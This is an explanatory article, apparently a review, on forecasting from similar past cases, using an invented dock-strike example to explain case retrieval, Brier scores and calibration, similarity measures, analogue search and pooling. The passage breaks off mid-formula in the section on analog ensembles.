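# Forecasting from similar past cases: does retrieval improve machine forecasts and their calibration?

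## Forecasting from past cases, and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting from past cases means predicting how a situation will turn out from how similar past situations ended. A manufacturer may predict a new product's sales from the sales history of an older one, and a loan officer may turn down a company because a similar company failed. Programs that solve problems this way date from the early 1980s. Language models, AI models trained on large amounts of text, can now forecast answers to questions about the future, and some also draw on past cases.

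In an invented example, dockworkers at a port walk out, and a shipping company wants the probability that the strike will end within 14 days. It has records of ten earlier strikes at comparable ports, seven of which ended within 14 days. Each earlier strike is a *case*, a past situation with a known outcome, and together the ten form the *case base*, the collection a forecaster can search. The new strike is the *target*. A case similar enough to the target to inform the forecast is an *analogue*. If the company treats all ten strikes as comparable with the target, they make up a *reference class*, and seven in ten is its *base rate*.

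The company could answer 70%. This is *pooling*, which combines the outcomes of several cases, by counting them or by taking an average that gives closer cases more weight, without correcting for how each case differs from the target. Or the company could start from the closest analogue, a strike that ended on day 11, and notice that a government mediator had joined those talks while nobody is mediating now. If the company estimates that a mediator shortens a strike by about five days, it would expect this strike to end around day 16, and the probability of an end by day 14 would fall below 50%. This is *adjustment*, and more exactly *causal adjustment*, because the five days are the mediator's estimated effect on the strike's length. Human forecasters often do a bit of both, starting from a base rate and then moving away from it.

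### The four steps of case-based reasoning

Case-based reasoning is the branch of AI that solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing information from it. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, divided the process into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Retrieving means finding the most similar case or cases. Reusing means turning them into a proposed answer to the new problem, either by copying the old solution or by adapting it to the differences between the two situations. Revising means testing the proposed answer, for instance in the real world, and repairing it if it fails. Retaining means storing whatever part of the experience will help with future problems.

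The scheme fits forecasting well, except for the revising step. Pooling and adjustment are both ways of reusing cases. Retaining is easy, because once the dock strike ends it becomes the eleventh case and the base rate moves to 8 in 11 or 7 in 11. Revising is harder. A mechanic who tries a repair soon learns whether it worked, but the shipping company has to wait up to 14 days, and by then nobody needs the forecast. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note the same obstacle for language-model systems, where checks made before the outcome can reject a malformed or inconsistent answer but cannot verify the prediction. A forecaster can still correct its habits in advance. If events that it put at 90% have happened only 75% of the time, it can lower its next 90% forecast.

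Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, apply the four steps to language-model agents and represent a case as a record with four fields: the problem, the solution, the outcome and metadata such as the date. For a strike, these would be the dispute, what the parties did about it, the day it ended, and when and where it took place. Tests of forecasters depend on the date because researchers usually test on old questions whose answers they already know. A case that ended after the supposed forecast date would give the forecaster information that was not yet available, a problem called *information leakage*.

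The choice between pooling and adjusting already appears in Aamodt and Plaza's 1994 paper. They describe "instance-based" methods, which store each case as little more than a row of features and a label, and need a relatively large number of cases to make up for having no background knowledge. In typical case-based methods, each case is detailed and the program modifies an old solution, usually with the help of general knowledge, such as a model of anatomy in medical diagnosis. Pooling therefore needs many cases, while adjusting can work with few if the forecaster knows something about how the differences between cases affect the outcome.

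### Retrieving cases and retrieving news

AI researchers use "retrieval" for two activities that have little in common for a forecaster. To forecast how a strike will end, a system can retrieve earlier strikes and their outcomes, or it can retrieve news about the current strike, such as reports that the union has rejected an offer or that talks resume on Thursday. News can change a forecast substantially, but a base rate has to come from situations that are already over.

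Most event forecasters called "retrieval-augmented" retrieve news but not similar past cases. In the system described in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes search queries, fetches articles from news services, discards those it rates as irrelevant, summarises the rest and reads the summaries before it forecasts. This design is still in use. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training forecasting agents, and *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), on environments for testing them, both describe a search tool that returns dated articles, five at a time by default, and a second tool that blocks anything published after the forecast date. An agent could use such a search tool to find reports of old strikes, but it would have to assemble the cases itself, because the search ranks articles by their relevance to a query, not by how closely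 one strike resembles another. Long strikes also get more news coverage than short ones, so a base rate built from headlines would probably be too pessimistic about how soon strikes end.

The people who build these systems want base rates. *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) reports interviews with 15 builders of prize-winning forecasting bots. The tournament's template searches the news and then combines several model forecasts. When builders looked for a base rate to start from, they often used the current forecast of a human crowd or a prediction market, which reflects other people's opinions about the target question rather than a count of past outcomes. Even those forecasts were hard to find because, as one builder put it, "you don't have the exact same question".

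A cheaper substitute is to have the model supply the base rate from memory. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that first requests the historical frequency of similar events, then an adjustment for the particulars, and finally: ["Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?"]

The prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* follow the form of a base rate and an adjustment, but they involve no retrieval. The model answers from what it learned in training, so nobody can inspect the hundred cases, which may not exist.

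Systems that look up past cases mostly forecast numbers. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, the systems that retrieve stretches of history work on series such as prices or energy demand, while event forecasters search the news. *AlphaCast* (2025) describes a case library for number series that supplies a summary of how a cluster of similar histories developed, along with the single most similar history and its outcome. For events, the system in *ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) learns from *resolved questions*, which are forecasting questions whose answers are now known. It keeps general lessons about which factors matter and how confident to be, but does not give the forecaster the individual cases.

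### The Brier score

The usual measure for comparing these methods is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed for rain forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the company says 70%, its score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the strike ends in time and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In early 2024, Halawi and colleagues measured 0.149 for the human crowd and 0.179 for their own system, and models have improved since.

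Because the gap is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. If the score used the absolute gap instead, a forecaster who believed 70% would do best by stating 100%.

Brier scores in different papers can be on different scales. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2. The paper's ten example forecasts score 0.19, while forecasting the observed rain frequency of 30% every time would score 0.42. Today's usual scale for yes-or-no questions runs from 0 to 1, which makes those scores 0.095 and 0.21.

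### Calibrated and useless

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events that it puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is only part of what the Brier score measures, and a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 shows what the rest is. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives it as:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − Pₖ)²

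resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

N is the number of forecasts, Pₖ is the k-th distinct probability the forecaster uses, nₖ is the number of times it uses Pₖ, fₖ is the fraction of those times that the event happened, and b is the overall base rate. Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecaster distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events.

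Suppose three forecasters predict whether each of twenty new strikes will end within 14 days, and fourteen do. The base-rate forecaster gives every strike a 70% chance. The sorter gives ten strikes a 90% chance, and nine of them end in time. It gives the other ten a 50% chance, and five of them do. The overconfident sorter divides the strikes in the same way but gives the two groups chances of 100% and 30%. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three forecasters.

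| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Sorter | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Overconfident sorter | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.195 | 0.15 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help decide which ships to reroute because it gives the same probability for every strike. The overconfident sorter is badly calibrated but still scores better. Brier noted in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, and that one also has to know how often the forecaster gives probabilities close to 0 or 1.

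Siegert shows that the same terms can be written as differences between scores. Replacing the overconfident sorter's 100% and 30% with the frequencies that actually followed, 90% and 50%, lowers its score from 0.195 to 0.17. The difference, 0.025, is its reliability term. A forecaster can therefore recover that loss by relabelling its probabilities, without learning anything more about strikes. Relabelling cannot fix poor resolution. In a worked example from Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition*, 64 forecasts score 0.199, and perfect relabelling would lower that by only 0.012.

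The decomposition needs care with small samples. If a forecaster never states the same probability twice, each fₖ rests on one event and is either 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty and the whole Brier score counts as miscalibration, so the split is uninformative. Analysts therefore group nearby probabilities into bins, but the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. The fixed base rate can also be too easy a benchmark. When Siegert scored seasonal temperature forecasts with a relative of the Brier score that handles numerical outcomes, the resolution term fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees once the reference forecast accounted for the previous year's temperature.

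### Expected calibration error

Many AI papers also report *expected calibration error* (ECE). The analyst sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. The overconfident sorter's ECE is half of 0.1 plus half of 0.2, or 0.15.

ECE does not reward resolution, so the base-rate forecaster gets a perfect score of zero. ECE can also miss errors within a bin. Suppose a forecaster gives 62% to five strikes that all end in time and 78% to five others, of which only two do. In a bin from 60% to 80%, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 70%, so the gap is zero, even though the forecaster gave the lower probability to the group that ended in time more often.

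Real systems can also rank differently on Brier score and calibration error. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, tested several forecasters on ForecastBench, a public benchmark of forecasting questions. One of them works from past cases. For a question about whether an economic series will rise by a given date, it counts how often the series rose over earlier periods of the same length, then moves the result towards a neutral value and corrects slightly for unusually high or low starting points. It had a Brier score of 0.1876 and a calibration error of 0.0240. A system that chose between this method and a more conservative one had a slightly better Brier score, 0.1846, though the difference is small enough to be chance, and a calibration error of 0.0649. A hypothetical system that picks the best method for each question with hindsight had by far the best Brier score,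 0.1196, but the worst calibration error in that comparison, 0.2369.

### What the evidence has to settle

Retrieved cases can improve forecasts in two ways, which the decomposition measures separately. They can bring an overconfident forecaster's probabilities closer to the recorded frequencies, which improves reliability, or help the forecaster tell short strikes from long ones, which improves resolution. Pooling the same ten strikes for every target can improve only reliability, because every target gets the same forecast of 70%. Improving resolution requires choosing different cases for different targets or adjusting the forecast for each target.

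The other question is whether adjusting an analogue beats pooling many cases. Adjustment can use a fact that the base rate ignores, such as the missing mediator, but each correction is an estimate and can be wrong. How a system adjusts matters too. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecaster that fixes a starting probability and then updates it factor by factor. The full system scored 0.0764, and a version without a check that the factors are independent scored 0.0824. That experiment compares ways of adjusting, so it doesn't show whether adjusting beats pooling. Testing that requires scoring the adjusted and pooled forecasts on the same targets, from the same case base.

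## Finding cases that are similar in the ways that matter

A program that forecasts from similar cases must measure how similar two cases are. When each case is a row of measurements, the usual choice is *Euclidean distance*, the straight-line distance between two points, where a smaller distance means a closer match. The program takes the difference between the target and the past case on each variable, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root.

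The result depends on the units. Suppose the new dock strike involves 2,000 workers, and the union's pay demand is 4 percentage points above the employer's offer. Strike A involved 2,100 workers and a gap of 10 points, and lasted 30 days. Strike B involved 2,600 workers and a gap of 5 points, and lasted 9 days. The distances from the target depend on how the program counts workers:

| Measure of workforce | Distance to strike A | Distance to strike B | Nearest case |
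|---|---|---|---|
| Single workers | 100.2 | 600.0 | A (30 days) |
| Thousands of workers | 6.0 | 1.2 | B (9 days) |
| Standard deviations | 2.0 | 1.2 | B (9 days) |

When workers are counted individually, the distance to A is √(100² + 6²), so the pay gap barely affects it. When they are counted in thousands, the distance is √(0.1² + 6²), which is almost entirely the pay gap. This change of unit alone cuts the forecast from 30 days to 9.

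The last row shows the standard remedy, which is to divide each variable by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies across cases (here 500 workers and 3 points). This removes the effect of the units. It also assumes that a typical difference in workforce matters exactly as much as a typical difference in pay gap. A weighted distance makes such assumptions explicit:

distance² = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ)²

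Here xᵢ is the target's rescaled value on variable i, cᵢ is the case's value, and wᵢ is the weight on that variable. In the example, strike A becomes the nearest case again if the weight on the workforce is more than about 2.8 times the weight on the pay gap. Choosing the weights therefore requires a judgment about what makes strikes long or short.

### Why close matches are scarce

Each variable added to the matching criteria makes close matches rarer. Suppose a past strike has a one-in-ten chance of resembling the target on any one variable, and the variables are independent. Then about one strike in a hundred resembles it on two variables, and one in a million on six. If a company has ten strikes on file, about one should match on any given variable, and almost certainly none will match on all six.

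Close matches are extremely hard to find in weather records. Forecasters have long looked for past weather maps that resemble today's to see what followed, on the assumption that similar starting conditions tend to develop in similar ways. In 1969, Edward Lorenz used these naturally occurring analogues to study how predictable the atmosphere is. *AI-Informed Model-Analogs* (Landsberg, Newman and Barnes, 2025) cites a 1994 estimate by van den Dool that it would take more than 10³⁰ years of data to find two flow patterns over the Northern Hemisphere that match to within observational error.

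The one-in-ten arithmetic suggests where such a number can come from. If a weather map had 33 independent features, all of them would match about once in 10³³ days, or roughly 3 × 10³⁰ years. Real weather doesn't divide so neatly into independent features, but a hemisphere has many regions that can differ.

With many variables, the nearest case is also only slightly nearer than the rest. Suppose the target and the cases vary independently on d standardised, normally distributed variables. The squared distance between any two of them averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). The relative spread is therefore √(2/d), which is 100% with two variables and 10% with 200. The squared distance to the nearest of 300 cases would typically be less than 1% of the average with two variables, and about three quarters of the average with 200.

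A forecaster can respond by accepting rougher matches, enlarging the case base, or ignoring variables that don't matter. Landsberg and colleagues do all three.

### Learning which differences matter

Landsberg and colleagues forecast summer temperatures in the midwestern United States a month ahead and winter winds high over the North Atlantic one to two months ahead. The observational record they use goes back only to 1940, so they search simulated weather instead. Their cases come from 19 runs of a climate model, each covering 1850 to 2100, for a total of almost 4,800 simulated years.

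Earlier analogue forecasters either matched the whole globe, which requires a huge case base, or chose a region by hand, which requires knowing in advance what drives the weather there. Landsberg and colleagues have a neural network learn a weight for every point on the map, a grid of numbers they call a mask. Training works on pairs of past states:

1. The program takes two weather maps and multiplies both by the mask.
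2. It computes the average squared difference between the weighted maps.
3. From that single number, it predicts how different the weather in the target region will be a month or so later.
4. It compares the prediction with the actual difference and changes the mask to reduce the error.

The mask must average 1 across the map, so adding weight in one place means removing it elsewhere. After training on many pairs, the mask gives the most weight to places where a difference today tends to go with a difference later. To make a forecast, the program finds the simulated states closest to the present one under the mask and averages what followed them, using 50 analogues for the temperature forecasts. This is still pooling because the program does not adjust the individual analogues.

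The researchers measured skill as the proportion by which a method's error falls below the error of always forecasting the long-run average. On temperatures from the real weather record, the learned mask raised skill by 51% over the baselines, which included matching the whole globe and matching only the target region. On simulated weather the gain was 17%. These are relative gains on small skill scores, since no method beat the long-run average by much. For winds, the gain in classification accuracy on real weather was only 1%. The advantage grew when the forecast was for an unusually hot or cold month, which a forecaster can see before the outcome is known.

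When searching for similar past cases, other variables can matter more than the one being forecast. The mask for the wind forecasts used maps of present winds and surface temperatures, and skill fell further when the researchers deleted the temperatures than when they deleted the winds. Much of the mask's weight on temperature lay over the eastern tropical Pacific, where El Niño develops, thousands of miles from the winds being forecast.

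Learning weights requires many outcomes. Ten strikes make 45 pairs, too few to learn reliable weights for more than a handful of variables, so the shipping company would have to rely on judgement. The simulated library has a drawback too, because any systematic error in the climate model carries over into the cases.

### Comparing texts by their embeddings

News stories and forecasting questions come as text, with no columns to subtract. The usual solution is an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, after training that gives texts with related meanings similar lists. Programs usually compare two lists, u and v, by their *cosine similarity*:

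cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom line divides that sum by the lengths of the two lists. The result is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3). If every list has length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2cos(u, v), so ranking cases by either measure gives the same order.

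An embedding therefore has weights too, but the network's training has set them and the individual numbers have no readable names, so the shipping company cannot turn up the weight on whether a mediator has joined the talks. Embeddings can also put texts with opposite implications close together. "The union accepted the offer after a week of talks" and "the union rejected the offer after a week of talks" differ by one word, but that word decides whether the strike is over. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of embeddings, which capture what a text is about but often miss negation, cause and the role an event plays in a story.

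### Surface and structural similarity

The standard way to describe this problem comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner, who distinguished two kinds of similarity in 1983. Two situations have *surface similarity* if they involve the same kinds of things, such as ports, unions and cranes. They have *structural similarity* if the things in them are related in the same way, so that the same causes lead to the same effects.

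Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026), in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, illustrate the difference with a drone maker that plans to charge by the flight hour instead of selling its drones. A good analogue is Rolls-Royce, which has kept ownership of jet engines, charged airlines by the hour and borne the risk of breakdowns. The more obvious analogue, a razor company that sells a durable handle and then earns steady income from blades, fits less well because razor companies profit from the blades, whereas spare parts and maintenance are a cost to the drone maker. A search for words like "drone" or "aircraft" might find Rolls-Royce, but only because both companies are in aviation.

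Structural similarity matters in forecasting because a past outcome is a better guide when its causes are also present in the new case. Suppose the last strike at a port ended because the port was about to lose its largest customer, and there is no such threat in the current strike. A pilots' strike just before a holiday weekend may then be more informative than the earlier port strike. An actor's past behaviour can mislead in the same way. In FutureSearch's *Bad forecasts from frontier agents*, a language-model agent gives a 95% probability on a question about EU sanctions against Iran because it relies on a pattern of regular amendments that no longer fits the situation.

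Khojasteh and colleagues tested how well embeddings can match stories by structure alone. Their main benchmark has 1,096 short stories, each with two candidates, one of which shares its underlying plot. In the "far" items, the right candidate has a different setting from the original, so a story about overwork might match one about a break-up. A language model split each story into events, and a program then paired up the events of two stories by cosine similarity and added up the scores. With the model Qwen3-8B, this procedure chose correctly in 24% of the far items, compared with 50% for guessing. A score this far below chance means that the embeddings led the program to the wrong story, which in many items had a setting similar to the original's.

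The researchers then had the language model rewrite each event in general terms before comparing the stories, so that "Johnny had too many projects" became "tasks workload". Accuracy on the far items nearly doubled, to as much as 47%, but was still no better than guessing. On items where the right story shared the setting, the same procedure scored 67% without the rewriting and 63% with it. Rewriting cases in abstract terms removed most of these small models' bias towards surface matches but did not make them reliable at matching structure.

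Larger models do much better. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) took stories from the same collection and had models rank a set of candidates for each one. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 when every true analogue comes before every false one. Ranking by cosine similarity between embeddings from a small Llama model scored 0.32. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 0.82 when they read the stories and rated 20 candidates directly. Much of the difference probably comes from model size, since small Llama models scored only 0.35 when asked to rate the stories themselves.

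This suggests that event forecasters could use embeddings to narrow a large case base to a few dozen candidates, then have a strong language model read those. The embedding step is the weak point, because the language model can't recover a structurally similar case that the embeddings have discarded. A ranking also always puts some case first, so a model that ranks cases well may still fail to recognise when none of them fits.

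### Missed analogies and spurious ones

*Precision* and *recall* measure those separate abilities. Precision is the share of the analogies someone uses that are valid, and recall is the share of the valid analogies that they find.

*Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025), an earlier version of the study by Sen and colleagues, measured both in 199 business students and 60 runs of GPT-4. The students and GPT-4 read two stories. In one, a doctor destroys a tumour by aiming several weak beams at it from different directions, which spares the surrounding tissue. In the other, shipwrecked sailors report that dolphins pushed them to safety, but dolphins push people in all directions and only the sailors pushed towards land survived to report it.

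Each participant then got one of two business problems. In one, a factory needs more supplies than either its road or its railway can carry, and the intended solution is to split the deliveries over several routes, like the beams. In the other, a company runs a voluntary training course in which those who finish become 23% more productive, but when it makes the course compulsory, productivity falls by 8%. Employees whose work suffered had been free to quit the pilot, so its results came only from those who stayed, as with the sailors. Some participants were told that one of the stories could help, but not which one. Afterwards, participants reported which stories they had used.

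Adding up the two problems, the counts for those who got the hint were:

| | Used the right story | Used the wrong story | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30 of 92 | 12 of 92 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The students missed two thirds of the valid analogies. GPT-4 missed none, but it also reported using the wrong story in 29 of 30 runs, so it barely distinguished the right story from the wrong one. A program that answered "both stories" every time would have a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1. Without the hint, GPT-4 never reported using either story, which suggests that it treated the hint as an instruction to find an analogy.

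These figures are self-reported, and the students were novices in business strategy. In the published study, Sen and colleagues extended the test to eight language models and 512 responses, and found that the pattern depends on the model. With the hint, recall generally reached 100%, while precision varied widely and rose to about 90% in some models that reason step by step before answering. The reasoning models' mistakes were harder to spot. Weaker models tended to link "targeted beams" to "targeted training". Reasoning models more often produced the argument that, since the doctor divided one beam into several, the company should replace its single training course with one for each department. This argument is coherent, but it doesn't account for the employees who dropped out.

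Missing comparable cases and including spurious ones affect a forecast differently. Suppose seven of ten truly comparable strikes ended within 14 days. If the company finds only five of them, chosen at random, its estimate is still 70% on average, but the standard error grows from about 14 percentage points to 20. If it finds all ten and adds ten that are not comparable, of which three ended in time, its estimate falls to 50%. Spurious cases bias the estimate, and adding more of them makes the bias worse. They can do even more harm when a forecaster adjusts from a single analogue, because one bad match can be the entire starting point.

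### Searching history for analogues

History offers many more cases to choose from than the two stories in the business experiment. Historians have found that politicians in particular tend to settle on the first analogy that comes to mind. *Past Meets Present* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could search more widely, using 20 events with well-known analogues, such as the 1918 influenza for the Covid-19 pandemic, and 160 events without an accepted analogue.

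Some of their methods retrieved a past event from a fixed collection, either by taking the one with the most similar embedding or by having a language model choose among the ten most similar. Others had the model propose analogues from memory and check on Wikipedia that they had happened. In the most elaborate method, the model proposed five candidates, judged them, and proposed others if none was suitable.

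To score the results, GPT-4 summarised the topic, background, process and result of both events and rated how similar they were on each at an abstract level. The formula then subtracted points for shared words, to reward less obvious analogies. The maximum score is 7.7. On the 160 events, with GPT-3.5 as the model under test, picking the event with the nearest embedding scored 3.64 and choosing among the ten nearest scored 3.21. Proposing an analogue directly from memory scored 3.69, and the method with repeated proposals scored 3.93.

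Li and colleagues conclude that generating analogues works better than retrieving them, because no fixed collection covers all of history. Their evidence is weaker for forecasting than it first appears. GPT-4 rated the analogues that GPT-3.5 proposed directly as less similar, on all four aspects, than those retrieved by nearest embedding. The generated analogues scored higher overall only because they shared fewer words with the original event, and a forecaster has no reason to penalise shared words. The scoring formula also gives an event's result twice the weight of its background, but a forecaster doesn't yet know the target's result and has to rely mostly on its background. The three history annotators ranked only the outputs of the generating methods, so they didn't compare generation with retrieval.

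Two other findings apply more directly to forecasting. The models rejected their own candidates and asked for a new set in only about 10% of cases, much as GPT-4 accepted nearly every story in the business experiment. The wording of the target could also change the analogue. The system returned the storming of the Bastille when the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol was described as a protest by people who felt unheard, and the Reichstag fire when it was described as an attempt to overturn a legitimate election. For the Snowden leaks, however, both descriptions led to the Pentagon Papers. In forecasting, two neutral-looking summaries of the same strike could also lead to different cases and different forecasts. Running the search on several descriptions would at least show how much the answer depends on the wording.

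### Which cases get recorded

A perfect similarity measure can still only search the cases that somebody has stored. If the outcome of a case affects its chance of getting into the case base, the base rate is off. Let b be the true base rate, r₁ the chance that a case enters the records if the event happened, and r₀ the chance if it did not. Then:

recorded base rate = b·r₁ / (b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₀)

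If 70% of strikes end within 14 days, but a newspaper archive covers every long strike and only half of the short ones, the share of short strikes in the archive is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.30), or 54%. Collecting a thousand strikes from the same archive would give a more precise estimate of 54%. The record of the training course in the business problem had the same flaw, because it included only the employees who stayed.

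Gaps in the records do less harm when they depend on something the forecaster already matches on. If an archive omits strikes at small ports, regardless of how they end, a company facing a strike at a large port still gets an unbiased base rate by comparing it only with strikes at other large ports.

Fame also affects which cases are found, strongly so when a language model recalls them from memory. In the test by Li and colleagues, direct recall did well on events with famous analogues and poorly on others, and the researchers suspect that the famous pairings were in the models' training data. The recalled cases also tended to involve the same countries or people as the target event, which is again a surface similarity. Cases often become famous because they ended dramatically, so a set of famous cases will probably overstate the chance of a dramatic ending.

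The same selection affects the reputation of analogies themselves. Sen and colleagues point out that business lore is full of analogies that worked, and that nobody knows how many failed. Kodak did well by copying the razor-and-blade model for its cameras and film, but later misjudged digital photography by treating digital images as though they were film.

A company can avoid much of the problem by deciding which cases count before looking at how they ended. For example, it could start with a complete register of strike notices at large ports over the past twenty years and then look up the outcomes, rather than search the news for memorable dock strikes.

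## Pooling the outcomes of similar cases

Once the shipping company has its list of comparable strikes, the simplest forecast is a count. Let yᵢ be 1 if strike i ended within 14 days and 0 if it did not. The *k-nearest-neighbour* forecast q is the share of the k closest cases in which the event happened:

q = (1/k) Σ yᵢ

Seven strikes out of ten give 0.70. The tenth-closest strike has as much influence on this number as the closest. Distance weighting changes that by giving each case a weight wᵢ that falls as its distance dᵢ from the target grows, often 1/dᵢ²:

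q = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose the three closest strikes lie at distances 1, 2 and 4, and only the closest ran past 14 days. A plain count gives a 67% chance that the new strike ends within 14 days. Weighting by inverse squared distance gives weights of 1, 1/4 and 1/16, which lowers the forecast to 0.3125/1.3125, or 24%. The closest strike has 76% of the total weight. The *effective number of cases*, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², measures this concentration and is 1.6 here. It equals k when all k weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single case dominates.

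Another correction pulls the forecast towards a base rate from a broader reference class. Forecasters call this *shrinkage*:

q = (Σ yᵢ + m·b) / (k + m)

Here b is the broader base rate, and m is the number of imaginary "pseudo-cases" in which the event happened at that rate. If half of strikes across all industries end within 14 days, adding ten pseudo-cases at 0.5 changes the company's forecast to (7 + 5)/(10 + 10), or 0.60. With 70 successes in 100 port strikes, the same ten pseudo-cases would give 0.68, because they carry less weight when there are more real cases.

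The best m depends on how much groups of strikes differ. If the true probabilities for groups such as dockworkers, pilots and teachers vary around b with standard deviation τ, a good choice is m = b(1 − b)/τ² − 1. This is exact when the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Ten pseudo-cases at 0.5 therefore correspond to groups that typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points. If they differ by 30 points, m should be about 2.

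### What a single case is worth

Copying the outcome of one similar case is a poor way to forecast a yes-or-no event, even when the case is a perfect match. Suppose the target and the past case are strikes that each have probability p of ending in time. The forecaster says 100% if the past strike ended in time and 0% if it did not. The squared error is 0 if the two strikes have the same outcome and 1 if they differ, so the expected Brier score is 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.7 this is 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Copying beats 50% only if p is above about 85% or below about 15%.

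Averaging k independent cases with the same probability p gives an expected score of

p(1 − p)(1 + 1/k)

The first part, p(1 − p), comes from the randomness of the target's outcome, which no forecaster can remove. The second, p(1 − p)/k, comes from the randomness of the past cases' outcomes. At p = 0.7, the best possible score is 0.21 and pooling ten cases gives 0.231, which is 90% less avoidable error than copying a single case.

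Shrinkage can improve on this. Adding ten pseudo-cases at 0.5 gives an average forecast of 0.60 when the true probability is 0.7, but the forecast varies half as much from one sample of ten strikes to another. The expected score falls from 0.231 to 0.225. If the true probability were 0.9, the same shrinkage would worsen the score from 0.099 to 0.132. Shrinkage helps here only when the true probability is between about 26% and 74%, so the broader base rate has to be roughly relevant.

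A single case still provides some evidence, though it is weak. With the same ten pseudo-cases used for shrinkage, one past strike moves the forecast from 50% to 55% or 45%, and the expected score at p = 0.7 is 0.245. To infer more from one analogue, a forecaster needs to know more than whether it ended in time, such as when and why it ended.

### How many cases to pool

The formula above favours as many cases as possible, but it assumes that all of them share the target's probability. In practice each added case is less similar than the one before. Suppose the target's probability is 70%, the closest strike's is 69.8%, and it drops by another 0.2 points with each further strike on the list. The expected Brier scores are then:

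| Cases pooled | All equally similar | Each less similar than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.421 |
| 10 | 0.231 | 0.232 |
| 50 | 0.214 | 0.217 |
| 100 | 0.212 | 0.223 |
| 200 | 0.211 | 0.252 |

The best pool in the right-hand column has about 50 strikes. With 200, the forecaster does worse than if it always said 50%. The error due to chance falls in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of strikes pooled, while the squared bias in this example grows with k². If similarity drops faster as the pool grows, the best pool is smaller.

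The same pattern appears in real data, though using too many cases may raise error only slightly. *Déjà vu* (Kang, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2019) forecasts 3,830 yearly, quarterly and monthly series, mostly business and economic, by finding similar series in a collection of 95,000 others. The program removes each series' seasonal pattern, smooths the series and divides it by its last value, so that series of different sizes are comparable. It then ranks the other series by distance, takes the median of what happened next in the closest ones, and restores the target's scale and seasonal pattern. The error measure is the average miss divided by the typical miss of a simple rule that repeats the previous season's value. This error fell from 1.659 with one similar series to 1.446 with ten and 1.413 with a hundred, reached its lowest value of 1.411 at 500, and rose to 1.416 at 1,000.

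Large pools did more harm without the seasonal adjustment and smoothing. On quarterly series without this preparation, the error was lowest with ten cases, at 1.457, and rose to 1.507 with a thousand. At 500 cases, the preparation lowered the error by 17% on quarterly series and 19% on monthly ones, while going from ten to 500 prepared cases lowered the monthly error by 2%. Replacing one series' seasonal pattern with another's is a simple adjustment for a known difference, and making the cases comparable in this way before pooling them reduced the error more here than adding cases did.

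### The analog ensemble

In weather forecasting the main form of pooling is the *analog ensemble*, which Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues (2013) set out in *Probabilistic weather prediction with an analog ensemble*. It does not need two matching states of the whole atmosphere. The cases are past forecasts from a weather model, each paired with what a weather station then measured. A new forecast goes through these steps:

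1. The weather model runs once and predicts, for example, the wind at one station 24 hours ahead.
2. The program looks up the model's earlier 24-hour forecasts for that station and ranks them by their distance from the new one.
3. It takes the best matches and discards what the model predicted in each, keeping only what the station measured.
4. Those measurements are the forecast. If 6 of 20 exceeded 15 metres per second, the probability of a wind that strong is 30%.

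The distance in the second step is a weighted one:

distance = Σᵢ (wᵢ/σᵢ) √(Σⱼ (Fᵢ,ₜ₊ⱼ − Aᵢ,ₛ₊ⱼ)²)
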